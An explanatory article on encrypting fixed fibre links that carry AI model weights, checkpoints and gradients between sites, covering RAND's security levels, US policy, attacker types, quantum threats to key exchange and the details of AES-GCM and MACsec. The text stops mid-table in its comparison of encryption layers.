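# Protecting AI model weights on fixed links between sites

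## What moves between AI sites, and what protects it?

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training adjusts until the model does its task well. A frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, has hundreds of billions or even trillions of weights, stored in a file of up to a few terabytes. Developers of open-weight models publish this file, while developers of closed models keep it secret and sell only the model's answers. Developers still have to move a closed model's weights between sites, because they may train the model at one site and serve customers from another, and an outside evaluator or a government body may need a copy. Two sites that regularly exchange such data can use a fixed link, a permanent fibre connection between two known places. At each end of the link, a dedicated device called an encryptor encrypts everything leaving the site and decrypts everything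 arriving.

Anyone who copies the file has the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, explains why the copy is worth as much as the original. To build a comparable model from scratch, a rival needs the data, the algorithms and the computing power, and RAND cites training-cost estimates of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Besides the file, a thief needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, the arrangement of layers into which the numbers fit. RAND put the cost of running the model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word), and a skilled thief might infer the architecture from the weights themselves. The owner's monitoring and usage limits are on the owner's servers, so they don't apply to the copy. The original file also stays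 there, so the owner may not notice the theft, and nobody can recall the copy.

### What crosses the links

Closed developers rarely publish the size of their models, so this example uses an open one. Mistral (2026) reports that Mistral Large 4 has 1.05 trillion parameters, or weights, in total. At 16 bits each, they take up 2.1 terabytes, or 16.8 trillion bits. A link running at 400 gigabits per second moves that in 42 seconds. At 1 gigabit per second, the speed of a good office connection, it takes about 4.7 hours. Storing each weight in 8 bits halves both times. The model uses only 52 billion of its weights for any one token, but different tokens use different ones, so a thief needs the whole file.

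The traffic between sites includes checkpoints as well as finished weights. During training, the cluster (the thousands of AI chips that work on one model) regularly saves a checkpoint, a snapshot from which training can resume after a fault. A checkpoint also holds the training algorithm's working memory. In one common arrangement, this consists of a 32-bit copy of every weight and two 32-bit running averages, for a total of 12 bytes per parameter. For a model the size of Mistral Large 4, that is 12.6 terabytes, which takes a little over four minutes to send at 400 gigabits per second. A checkpoint from late in training is nearly as valuable to a thief as the finished model, and possibly more valuable to one who wants to train the model further.

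When a company spreads one training run over several clusters, the clusters also exchange gradients. A gradient is a list with one entry per weight, each giving the direction and strength of the change that would reduce the model's errors. Each cluster computes gradients on its own share of the data, and the clusters average them to keep their copies of the model in sync. One full set at 16 bits is again 2.1 terabytes, so operators compress the gradients, exchange them less often or pay for more fibre. An eavesdropper who records only gradients does not have the weights, but one who also has an early checkpoint and knows the training settings could apply the recorded changes to it and reconstruct a later version of the model.

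Links to evaluation sites and government facilities also carry smaller files. A secret test set loses its value once a developer can train on the questions, and a test of weapons knowledge may itself contain dangerous information. Test results can show an attacker which safeguards fail. Cryptographic keys are the smallest files. A 256-bit key is 32 bytes long, and an attacker who obtains it can read everything it protects.

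RAND considers the size of the weights an advantage for the defender, because large transfers are easier to spot and block. A security team has a fair chance of catching nearly five hours of unexplained traffic. It loses that chance on a link that the owner built to move whole models in under a minute, so the weights need another form of protection there.

### Who treats weights as a national asset

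Much of this field measures protection by the five security levels in RAND's report. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways of stealing weights. They defined each level by the attacker it should withstand, and each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Operations that it should thwart | Typical attackers | Some measures that bear on a link |
|---|---|---|---|
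| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists, untargeted mass attacks | Best-effort encryption of weights |
| SL2 | Most professional but opportunistic efforts | Individual professional hackers, capable groups with other priorities | Encryption in transit, no public channels |
| SL3 | Cybercrime and insider theft | Criminal syndicates, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | Dedicated devices for weights, two independent security layers |
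| SL4 | Most standard operations of leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on output rate, special hardware on external interfaces, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations of the top institutions | The most capable states, in a handful of cases | Weights on a completely isolated network, eight layers |

A company that encrypts its links well has thus met one requirement of SL2, the second of five levels. Another RAND guide, *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, also advises encrypting weights in storage and in transit. Most of what RAND adds at the higher levels concerns the sites and the people in them. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and expected that companies would need help from the national security community to reach it. It presented the levels as a guide for security teams, not as a formal standard.

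Nevo, the report's lead author, has since argued in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that the US government should develop the tools for SL5 now, so that they are ready if AI becomes critical to national security. His reasons are that a company bears only a fraction of the harm when an adversary compromises its systems, and that it falls behind its competitors if it alone spends heavily on security. *Beyond Corporate Promises*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), adds that the Chinese Communist Party could rapidly adapt stolen weights to its own ends.

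US policy is similar but less exact about what it protects. Its clearest measure is an export rule that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in January 2025. The rule controls the weights of certain advanced closed models, so sending them over fibre to another country could require a licence. In May 2025 BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule, and Commerce told its staff not to enforce it. A year later, BIS had still not formally repealed it. On 12 May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that the decision not to enforce was a rule that Commerce had to submit to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury explained at the time that the control on weights remained legally in effect and that exporters had to judge the risk for themselves.

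Later documents cover AI more broadly. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) has a heading on protecting commercial and government AI innovations. Executive Order 14409 (2 June 2026) makes it US policy to protect American intellectual property and technological advantages from foreign adversaries, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's summary, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, interprets the order as framing AI as both a strategic asset and a new route of attack.

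The same order may also add to the traffic. The law firm Morgan Lewis writes in *Executive Order Promotes Public Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026) that developers may give federal agencies early access to frontier models, on terms that cover confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk. Outsiders cannot tell whether access means a copy of the weights in a government building or only a connection through which officials question a model on the company's own servers. The White House finalized its voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it when CBS News reported on it in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

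The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, orders defence, energy and intelligence leaders to form partnerships with "willing" companies to secure the most advanced American AI, for instance by sharing threat intelligence, vetting staff and hardening data centres. It also orders the national security agencies to set up exchanges for sharing AI data and models across separate secure networks, which would put models on links inside the government too. The public text does not mention weights or classify any private model, though it provides for a classified annex.

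A model that a company trained with its own money is a trade secret, not classified information, however strategic officials think it is. US classification generally covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. RAND's SL5 recommends protection equivalent to that of Top Secret material, but it has no legal force. The National Security Agency (NSA) prescribes a list of algorithms, CNSA 2.0, for national security systems. A fixed link between two company sites is not normally such a system, so the company chooses its own encryption. Once an agency loads a copy of the weights onto a classified network, government rules apply to that copy. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) object to leaving so much to the companies and want the US government to treat the security of frontier laboratories as a national security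 responsibility.

Link encryption does not prevent distillation, a form of copying in which a rival puts large numbers of questions to a model and trains its own on the answers. The questions and answers pass through the service that the model's owner sells, and as The Next Web pointed out, the method requires no theft of weights. In April 2026 the White House accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of distillation on an industrial scale.

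### Cipher, key and signature

An encryptor does most of its work with a symmetric cipher, an algorithm that scrambles and unscrambles data with the same secret key at both ends. The cipher is usually the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) with a 256-bit key, and specialised chips can run AES at the full speed of a fast link. The encryptors often replace the key that encrypts the traffic, called the session key, so that one stolen key decrypts only a short stretch of traffic.

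Both ends must hold the same session key, and they cannot simply send it down the fibre that they distrust. Key establishment is any procedure that solves this problem. The common solution is public-key cryptography, in which each party has a private key that it keeps to itself and a matching public key that anyone may see. The oldest version is the Diffie–Hellman exchange:

1. The two ends agree openly on a large prime number p and a base g.
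2. One end picks a secret number a and sends gᵃ mod p, the remainder after dividing gᵃ by p. The other picks a secret b and sends gᵇ mod p.
3. Each end raises what it received to the power of its own secret. Both arrive at gᵃᵇ mod p and derive the session key from it.

An eavesdropper sees gᵃ mod p and gᵇ mod p and must recover a or b from them. This is the discrete logarithm problem, and nobody knows a practical way to solve it on an ordinary computer when p is large and well chosen. Elliptic-curve cryptography applies the same idea to points on a curve and uses shorter keys. RSA, the other widely used system, relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers into primes.

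The exchange alone does not prove who is on the other end. An attacker who cuts the fibre and sits in the middle can run a separate exchange with each end, pose to each as the other, and read everything while passing it on. The ends therefore need authentication, which a digital signature can provide. One end uses its private key to compute a value from the exchanged messages, and the other checks that value with the matching public key. This check is only as reliable as the evidence that the public key belongs to the right device.

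Quantum computers threaten some of these parts much more than others. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published an algorithm that would let a sufficiently large and reliable quantum computer find prime factors and discrete logarithms efficiently. Such a machine would break RSA, Diffie–Hellman and elliptic-curve cryptography, both for establishing keys and for signing. Longer keys would help little, because the effort needed to break them grows only modestly with their length. An attacker who records a key exchange and the traffic after it could break the exchange and decrypt the traffic years later, whereas a forged signature is useful only against future connections.

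An attacker has only Grover's algorithm, which Lov Grover published in 1996, to use against the cipher. It searches N possibilities in roughly √N steps. For a 256-bit key, that reduces the work from 2²⁵⁶ trials to about 2¹²⁸, and a machine that made a billion such steps per second would still need about 10²² years. A hundred machines would finish only ten times sooner. So AES with 256-bit keys can stay in use, but the session key has to reach both ends by a method that Shor's algorithm does not break, and there are three candidates.

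Post-quantum cryptography (PQC) is public-key cryptography that runs on ordinary computers but replaces factoring and discrete logarithms with problems for which nobody knows an efficient quantum algorithm. The main US standards, ML-KEM for key establishment and ML-DSA for signatures, rely on problems involving structured lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions with added algebraic regularity.

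Pre-shared keys are secret keys that staff install at both ends beforehand, for instance after a courier delivers them. Shor's algorithm does not work against them, but people have to generate, transport, guard and replace them.

Quantum key distribution (QKD) produces a shared key from light signals so faint that they contain about one photon each. An eavesdropper who measures these signals causes errors that the two ends can detect. QKD needs special optical equipment and a separate method to prove who is at the far end.

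### What a fixed link makes easier

An encryptor on a fixed link connects to one other device, and a technician can install that device's public key by hand. The link therefore doesn't need the outside authorities that vouch for public keys on the internet, where servers have to accept connections from strangers. Even a company that links five sites directly to one another has only ten pairs of encryptors, few enough for couriers to deliver a separate secret key to each pair.

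Owning the equipment at both ends also helps protect a link. A public website must keep supporting the older encryption methods that its visitors' software requires, and attackers have sometimes forced connections to use the weakest of them. The owner of a fixed link can allow only one method and change both encryptors on the same night. If a company owns one end and a government agency owns the other, they have to agree on the change first, which may take longer than the engineering work.

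Post-quantum keys and signatures are larger than the ones they replace. The extra size matters for a small sensor or a busy web server, but a few more kilobytes per key exchange are negligible on a link built to carry terabytes. The owner of such a link has enough bandwidth to combine several methods of key establishment.

The encryptors are in guarded buildings. RAND's benchmark calls for guards and logged visits at data centres from SL2 upwards, so an attacker cannot easily reach the devices that hold the keys. The fibre has no such protection, and it may run for many kilometres through ducts and under roads that neither site can watch. RAND lists eavesdropping and wiretaps among the ways to steal weights.

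## Who could attack the link, and for how long does a recording matter?

What an attacker can obtain depends on whether the attack starts beside the cable, in the path between the two encryptors, inside the carrier that runs the line, or inside an encryptor or one of the sites. Access to the fibre does not automatically give an attacker access to the weights.

### Four attackers

The simplest attacker taps the fibre and only listens. Bending a fibre slightly lets a little light escape, and a detector can read the signal from that light while the rest travels on. On an encrypted link, the attacker gets a complete copy of the encrypted traffic, including the messages the encryptors exchange to agree on a key. The attacker also learns when the sites communicate and how much they send, unless the encryptors hide this pattern. The attacker cannot read the contents without the session key, and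 cannot change them with a passive tap.

Intelligence agencies have collected traffic from private links in this way. On 30 October 2013 the *Washington Post*, citing documents Edward Snowden had taken from the NSA, reported that the NSA and its British counterpart GCHQ were copying traffic between Google's data centres and between Yahoo's. Google already encrypted its users' connections by default, but both companies sent much of the traffic between their own sites unencrypted because they regarded those links as private. According to one document, the programme had sent 181 million records to NSA headquarters in 30 days. Google had already begun to encrypt these links and sped up the work, and Yahoo promised in November to encrypt its own. If the links had been encrypted, the agencies could still have stored the scrambled traffic.

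The 2013 documents also mention an unnamed telecommunications operator that gave the agencies access, so the agencies may never have touched a cable. AI developers, too, often lease fibre, or capacity on it, from a carrier, which runs the cables and the equipment along them. An attacker who controls the carrier's equipment gets the same encrypted copy as someone tapping the cable, but can collect from many links at once and from another country. They can also delay, reroute or cut the traffic. If the carrier sells encryption as part of its service and holds the keys, the attacker may be able to read everything, so owners have good reason to keep the encryptors and their keys inside their own buildings.

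In the autumn of 2024, American newspapers reported that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that US officials link to China's Ministry of State Security, had broken into US carriers' networks. On 13 November the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that Chinese hackers had stolen customers' call records, intercepted the communications of a small number of people in government and politics, and copied information about court-ordered wiretaps. By the end of December the White House counted nine American carriers among the victims. In August 2025 US agencies and their foreign partners reported that the intruders had altered carriers' routers to keep long-term access and set some devices to copy passing traffic. These statements concern telephone and internet networks, not links between AI sites, but a carrier may run both.

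An active attacker inserts equipment into the path and poses to each site as the other. This works only if the attacker has stolen a site's private signing key, can forge its signatures, or finds an encryptor that does not check them properly. The attacker can then read and alter everything the sites send during the impersonation, for instance by replacing the weights with a sabotaged version. Earlier recordings stay unreadable if the encryptors used fresh secrets for every session and deleted them afterwards. Cutting into the fibre briefly interrupts the signal, which an attentive operator might notice.

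An attacker inside an encryptor can read the traffic without deceiving anyone, because one side of the device handles it unencrypted. A software flaw, a tampered component or a dishonest administrator can provide this access. The attacker only needs to smuggle out the session key, rather than terabytes of data, because an accomplice tapping the fibre can use the key to decrypt the traffic. An insider with access to the weights can copy the file at one of the sites without attacking the link. Better key establishment would not stop either attacker.

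The most capable states can attempt all of these attacks at once. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, compares the top attacker to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. They can spend years and up to $1 billion on one operation, and they build on access their state has developed over decades. That budget is about five times the estimate RAND cites for the cost of training Gemini Ultra, so such an attacker presumably wants something that money alone cannot quickly buy. The draft's main example of a target is a laboratory close to automating its own AI research.

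Thiergart and colleagues require two encryptors from different suppliers, in series, on every connection between facilities, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. They still list as an open question whether anyone can secure a long-distance connection against a state of this kind.

### What a recording costs

A tapper who cannot read the traffic today can store it and wait, which is known as "harvest now, decrypt later". A US executive order of June 2026 said that foreign actors may already be doing this, according to the House Republican Policy Committee (2026). On 2 December the NSA said that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information for later decryption, as IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Ignore This'* (2026) reported. Outsiders can hardly check this, because a recording leaves no trace on the victim's computers.

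A link running at 400 gigabits per second carries 50 gigabytes a second in each direction, so recording one direction at full load for a year would produce about 1.6 exabytes, or 1.6 million terabytes. Encrypted data does not compress, so the attacker would have to store all of it. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte, the disks alone would cost about $32 million, which an operation with a budget of $1 billion could afford. Hiding the recording would be harder, since a 30-terabyte disk would fill up every ten minutes. The attacker would have to bring 144 disks a day to a secret room near the cable or build a second fast link to take the copy away.

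Recording a single model is far easier. A model the size of Mistral Large 4 is 2.1 terabytes, which fits on one disk and takes up about $42 of storage. An attacker who knows only the day of the transfer has to store up to 4.3 petabytes, which costs about $86,000. The transfer schedule is therefore worth protecting. An insider could reveal it, and so could a sudden burst of traffic on an otherwise quiet link.

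The attacker also needs the key exchange that produced the session key, and this may have happened well before the transfer. Each exchange takes up only a few kilobytes, so an attacker can record all of them and store other traffic only when it looks interesting.

### How long the contents stay valuable

Weights lose much of their value quickly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind closed ones. If the gap stays that small, a thief who records the encrypted transfer of a new closed model in early 2027 and decrypts it in 2030 gets capabilities that anyone could have downloaded since mid-2027.

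The gap may not stay that small. Developers of open models could stop publishing their best work, and a general measure of capability can miss a particular skill, such as finding software flaws. Thiergart and colleagues expect more of a frontier model's value to come from research inside the company and less from selling access. A company might then keep its best model to itself, and outsiders could infer little from the four-month gap about how far ahead that model was. Still, a thief gains most from such a model by running it at once. A delay of several years would destroy most of the advantage, so a recording is a poor way to steal capability unless the attacker expects to decrypt it soon.

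Some of the other material on these links keeps its value much longer:

- **Classified training data.** A model can memorise passages from its training data, and someone who has the weights can try to extract them. US rules generally provide for automatic declassification after 25 years, with exceptions for the most sensitive material.
- **Sensitive test sets.** An ordinary set of exam questions loses its value once developers retire it. The answers to a test of weapons knowledge may stay dangerous for decades.
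- **Flaws of models in service.** With the weights, a thief can search for inputs that defeat the model's safeguards, out of sight of the owner's monitoring. Such inputs stay useful while customers use the model, and perhaps longer if its successor shares much of its training.
- **Passwords and access tokens.** These work until somebody changes them. Cloudflare (2026), which carries traffic for many websites, advises organisations to replace every secret that passed through a system vulnerable to quantum computers, once they have upgraded it.

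It is harder to judge how long a recording matters if it contains algorithmic methods, the techniques that make training cheaper or models better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), another RAND report, cites evidence from 2012 to 2023 that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, two years of progress cut the computing power needed by a factor of eight. A thief can also apply a stolen method to the next model, and the weights can reveal some of the methods behind them. But the report also notes that methods are compact enough to leak in a conversation or from a visible screen, and rivals may find them independently. Such a secret might last a few years, but a company cannot count on keeping it for decades.

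### When RSA and elliptic curves could fall

Whether a recording is worth keeping also depends on when someone will be able to break the key exchange in it. Researchers estimate this by designing the attack in detail and counting the qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, that it would need. Physical qubits make frequent errors, so designers combine many of them into one reliable "logical" qubit. Most of the recent progress comes from using fewer physical qubits for each logical one and from shortening the calculation.

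Craig Gidney of Google produced the best-known estimates for RSA with a 2,048-bit key (RSA-2048), first with Martin Ekerå and then alone. *Pinnacle*, a design associated with the company Iceberg Quantum, and a paper from the company Oratomic followed in early 2026. *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (2026) cites both among its starting points. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* added an estimate in October 2026 for cat qubits, which are superconducting qubits designed to suppress one of the two main types of error.

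| Estimate | Key it would break | Type of machine | Physical qubits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2021 | RSA-2048 | Superconducting | 20 million |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | Superconducting | Under 1 million |
| Pinnacle, February 2026 | RSA-2048 | Uses more compact error-correcting codes | 100,000 |
| Oratomic, March 2026 | P-256, a common elliptic curve | Neutral atoms | 10,000 |
| *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, October 2026 | RSA-2048 | Superconducting cat qubits | 23,000 |

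Oratomic's figure is so low because lasers can move neutral atoms around, so any qubit can interact with many others, which makes error correction much more efficient. According to Cloudflare, neutral-atom machines need three or four physical qubits per logical qubit, against about a thousand on a typical superconducting machine. Superconducting machines are faster, however. In the same week, Google announced a much better method for breaking 256-bit elliptic curves. Valsorda explains in *A Cryptography Engineer's Perspective on Quantum Computing Timelines* that a superconducting machine could break them in minutes with this method. Gidney's RSA attack, by comparison, would take a little under a week.

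In *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis*, dated 22 November 2026, Li, Wang and colleagues used a search guided by language models to redesign Gidney's circuit. Gidney's method splits the work into thousands of small calculations, one for each of about twenty thousand prime numbers, and looks up a table separately for each prime. The new circuit shares each lookup among up to 24 primes. It needs fewer than a billion Toffoli gates, the logic operations that take up most of the calculation, which is up to 78.6 per cent fewer than Gidney's. This mostly shortens the attack, and the machine would still have to be almost as large, because the smallest version of the new circuit needs 1,306 logical qubits, against 1,323 for Gidney's smallest.

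None of these machines has been built. UA.News' *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days* notes that the largest array of qubits so far holds 6,100 atoms and is not a working computer for such calculations. The cat-qubit estimate also assumes that a qubit can go 100 years without one type of error, whereas Alice & Bob, the company behind the estimate, has reached an average of 44 minutes. If such errors occurred about once an hour, the attack would need about 45,000 qubits. As of October 2025, the largest number that a quantum computer had factored without shortcuts was 15, according to Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025). But that record is a poor guide to how much time remains, because Cloudflare expects quantum computers to break RSA less than three years after they overtake ordinary computers at factoring.

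Expectations have changed faster than the hardware. In that same October 2025 article, Cloudflare made what it called a wild guess that Google would reach one million qubits in 2045 if it doubled its count every year and a half. After the announcements of March 2026, Google set itself a 2029 deadline for moving to post-quantum cryptography, and Cloudflare inferred that Google was worried about a break as early as 2030. Cloudflare adopted the 2029 deadline too, and on 3 December Cloudflare (2026) moved its own target up to 2027, citing research that AI had accelerated. Careful companies set such deadlines early, so the dates are not forecasts of a break, but they do show that two well-informed companies no longer plan around the 2040s.

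Outsiders may also learn less from now on. Google published a mathematical proof that it has a method for attacking elliptic curves, but not the method itself, and Oratomic held back important details. Someone may therefore know a better attack than the best published one.

The warnings of December 2026 raise the possibility of a break that needs no quantum computer. The NSA said on 2 December that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use, but it did not name the systems. According to Cybernews' *No longer a drill*, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, advised people to assume that this meant anything using RSA or elliptic curves, while the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi objected that nothing supported the claim that 256-bit curves were broken. Valsorda interpreted the NSA's indirectly worded advice as a possible reason to abandon those curves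 sooner, according to Root.cz's *Cloudflare varuje před RSA a eliptickými křivkami, důkazy o prolomení ale chybí*. The NSA and two other US bodies said in a joint statement that they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The public evidence does not show that anyone can break RSA or elliptic curves today, but it is a reason not to rely on the slow growth of quantum hardware alone to keep them safe.

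### Is it already too late?

The mathematician Michele Mosca put the problem into a simple inequality. Let x be the number of years for which the data must stay secret, y the number of years that the move to new cryptography will take, and z the number of years until somebody can break the old kind. The owner has a problem if

x + y > z.

The reason is that the link will keep using the old cryptography for another y years. Data sent on the last day before the change must stay secret for x more years, until x + y years from now. If someone can break the old cryptography before then, an attacker with a recording can read that data while it still needs to be secret.

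If a company starts in January 2027 and needs one year to buy, test and install new encryptors at both ends, then y = 1. If the break comes in January 2030, then z = 3. The lifetimes in this table are assumptions, and the one for weights is three times Epoch's gap.

| Content of the link | x, in years | x + y | Result if z = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability of the weights | 1 | 2 | Safe, with a year to spare |
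| Flaws of a model with three years in service ahead | 3 | 4 | Readable a year too early |
| Algorithmic methods | 5 | 6 | Readable three years too early |
| Classified training data | 25 | 26 | Readable 23 years too early |

If the break came in 2035, only the classified data would fail the test. If it came within two years, even the weights would fail. The company controls only y, and on a fixed link with two encryptors it can make y short. But however quickly the company installs new encryptors, they will protect only future traffic, not classified data that an attacker recorded last year.

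An attacker with a quantum computer would have to break each recorded key exchange separately. If a link runs a fresh exchange every hour, a year of traffic contains 8,760 of them. The cat-qubit team estimates that breaking a 256-bit elliptic curve key takes 61.8 minutes, so the whole year would take just over a year of machine time. But a 42-second transfer normally falls under one session key, or two at most. Frequent new keys therefore slow down an attacker who wants to read everything on the link, but do little to protect one model whose transfer time the attacker knows.

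### Why forged signatures can wait, up to a point

An attacker can record a key exchange and break it later, because the recording keeps the public values and a machine built ten years from now can still compute the secrets behind them. The encryptor at the far end checks a signature while the connection is starting, so a signature forged after the session ends cannot affect that session and does not decrypt old traffic. An impersonator therefore needs a machine that can break the signing key while the encryptors still accept that key.

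For this reason most organisations replaced key establishment first. IBTimes UK reported that by December 2026, 73 per cent of browser connections to Cloudflare's network used post-quantum encryption but still relied on older certificates to prove identity. Google now gives priority to authentication, which makes sense only if a quantum computer may be a few years away. Cloudflare argues that the first machines would probably be slow and expensive, so their owners would use them on long-lived signing keys that give lasting access. Owners of faster machines might prefer to decrypt recordings, since the victim would never find out.

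An attacker can compute a private signing key from the public one before trying to connect, so a key that stays in use for years gives even a slow machine enough time. An ordinary computer can then use the private key to forge any number of signatures. The owner of a fixed link can prevent this by replacing both encryptors' signing keys before machines capable of this calculation exist. A technician can replace the keys by hand.

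The keys that protect the encryptor's own software are harder to replace. An encryptor accepts an update only if the manufacturer has signed it, and it often checks the signature with a public key built into the hardware. Anyone who can forge that signature can install software that leaks every session key. The NSA speaks of "trust now, exploit later", according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems*, and the agency's December advisory asks buyers to prioritize quantum-resistant protection for these keys. Infosecurity Magazine explains that they may otherwise have to replace the hardware. An encryptor installed in 2027 and kept for ten years will still rely on its built-in key in 2037, so the buyer has to decide on this protection before the purchase.

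## How is a fast fixed link encrypted?

Once two encryptors share a session key, however it reached them, they use AES-256 in Galois/Counter Mode (GCM) on nearly all fast links. GCM applies AES to a long stream of data and lets the receiver detect any change to it. The attack on AES that researchers published in 2026 works only against a shortened version of the cipher, so the practical dangers on a link come mostly from how the equipment uses AES.

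### One frame through an encryptor

Data-centre equipment mostly sends its data in Ethernet frames, which have addresses at the front and usually hold up to 1,500 bytes. An encryptor that works on such frames handles each one as follows:

1. The encryptor gives the frame the next packet number and combines this number with the sender's identifier. The result is a 96-bit nonce, a value that must occur only once under one key.
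2. It attaches a block counter to the nonce and encrypts the two together with AES, which yields 128 bits. It raises the block counter by one and repeats this until it has enough bits to cover the frame, which takes 94 blocks for 1,500 bytes. These bits are the keystream.
3. It combines the data with the keystream by XOR, an operation that gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. The result is the ciphertext.
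4. It computes a 128-bit authentication tag from the ciphertext and from the parts of the frame that stay readable, such as the addresses.
5. It sends the readable header, the packet number, the ciphertext and the tag down the fibre.
6. The encryptor at the far end recomputes the tag with its own copy of the key. It discards the frame if the tags differ or if it has already accepted a frame with that number.
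7. It generates the same keystream and applies XOR again, which restores the data.

For the i-th block of data Pᵢ and the nonce N, the encryption is

Cᵢ = Pᵢ ⊕ AES(N, i + 1),

where ⊕ stands for XOR. GCM reserves the block counter's first value for the tag:

T = AES(N, 1) ⊕ (X₁Hᵐ ⊕ X₂Hᵐ⁻¹ ⊕ … ⊕ XₘH).

The blocks X₁ to Xₘ contain the readable header, the ciphertext and the lengths of both. H is the secret value that AES produces from a block of 128 zeros, and it stays the same until the session key changes. The multiplication follows special rules that keep every product 128 bits long.

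No keystream block depends on the one before it, so a chip can compute many at once. A 400-gigabit-per-second link needs about 3.1 billion blocks per second in each direction. The receiver can check the tag before it releases any data without adding much delay, because a 1,500-byte frame takes only 30 nanoseconds to arrive.

### Why a nonce must never repeat

If an encryptor uses the same nonce for two frames under one key, it produces the same keystream for both. An eavesdropper can XOR the two ciphertexts, and the keystream cancels out:

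C ⊕ C′ = P ⊕ P′.

Anyone who knows or guesses the contents of one frame can then read the other. Guessing is often easy, because file headers and network messages follow fixed formats.

The two tags also let an attacker find H. Combining them cancels the AES(N, 1) term and leaves an equation in which H is the only unknown, which an ordinary computer can solve. An attacker who has H can alter recorded or passing frames and give them valid tags. In NIST's *Public Comments on SP 800-38D* (2021), a collection of replies to the US standards institute, the NSA calls this the "Forbidden Attack" and names Visa as a company caught repeating nonces. The NSA writes that the attacker learns "the key", meaning H, not the AES key. Even without a repeated nonce, a single successful forgery can reveal H, according to the IETF's *GCM-SST* (2025), a draft for a modified version of GCM.

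On a fixed link, each encryptor can easily avoid repeating a nonce by using a counter. Random nonces would be worse, because two random 96-bit values are likely to coincide after roughly 2⁴⁸ frames, which a full 400-gigabit link can send in about a week. If an encryptor loses its count in a power failure and restarts from 1 with the old key, it will repeat the nonces it has already used. It must therefore obtain a new session key before it resumes encrypting.

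### How soon the counter runs out

MACsec, the standard for encrypting Ethernet frames, originally had a 32-bit packet number. It allows about 4.3 billion frames per key. Each frame occupies more of the fibre than its own length, because MACsec adds 32 bytes and Ethernet adds 20 for the start signal and the gap between frames. At 400 gigabits per second, a fully loaded link therefore uses up the counter as follows:

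| Frame before encryption | Space on the fibre | Frames per second | 32-bit counter lasts | 64-bit counter lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 bytes | 116 bytes | 431 million | 10 seconds | About 1,400 years |
| 1,500 bytes | 1,552 bytes | 32 million | 2 minutes 13 seconds | About 18,000 years |

One key can protect 6.4 terabytes of data sent in large frames. That is enough for three copies of a model the size of Mistral Large 4, but the 12.6-terabyte checkpoint of such a model would use nearly the full capacity of two keys.

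The encryptors must have the next key before the counter fills, or traffic stops. In 2011, Seaman warned in *GCM Cipher Suites with Extended Packet Numbering* that MACsec's key agreement could only just keep up with a 400-gigabit link. The smallest frames would take 7.2 seconds to fill the counter, even without MACsec's 32 extra bytes per frame, rather than the little over 2 seconds he gave. But he was right that the counter could run out during a software upgrade, which can suspend key agreement for about 60 seconds while data keeps flowing. This would happen on a full link with frames averaging less than about 650 bytes.

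IEEE's *802.1AEbw-2013* (2013) solved the problem with a 64-bit packet number. The frame format did not have to change, because the frame carries only the lower 32 bits and the receiver works out the upper 32, as Intel explains in the guide to its MACsec circuit design. Juniper's *MACSec* page tells customers to turn on 64-bit numbering for every port of 40 gigabits per second or more.

With the longer counter, the next limit comes from AES itself. Under one key, AES never turns two different inputs into the same 128-bit output, whereas random blocks would occasionally repeat. After enough blocks, an attacker can use the missing repeats to rule out some possible contents. Preuß Mattsson's *Planned revision of NIST SP 800-38D* recommends the French security agency's limit, which for AES is 2⁵⁹ blocks per key. A 400-gigabit link would take 5.8 years to send that much. NIST still plans a variant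 of GCM with 256-bit blocks, according to its *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments on SP 800-38D* (2026). A fixed link that changes its key every hour does not need this variant, though operators that encrypt the traffic of many machines under one key may.

### At which layer to encrypt

Network engineers divide a connection into layers, and an owner can encrypt at several of them. The optical layer commonly uses the Optical Transport Network (OTN), a standard that packs all kinds of traffic into a continuous stream of equal-sized frames for a laser to send. MACsec encrypts traffic at the next layer up, Ethernet. The IPsec standard encrypts traffic at the layer above Ethernet, the Internet Protocol (IP), which routes packets across many networks. HAIPE is the NSA's stricter version of IPsec for government equipment.

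| Method | Bytes added per frame or packet | Delay added by encryption | Speeds in 2026 | What someone tapping the fibre still sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTN encryption | None, since the tag fits into spare space | Microseconds | Hundreds of gigabits per second per wavelength | An unbroken stream at constant speed |
| MACsec | 32 | Microseconds | 100 and 400 gigabits per second per port | Ethernet addresses, and the size and time of every frame |
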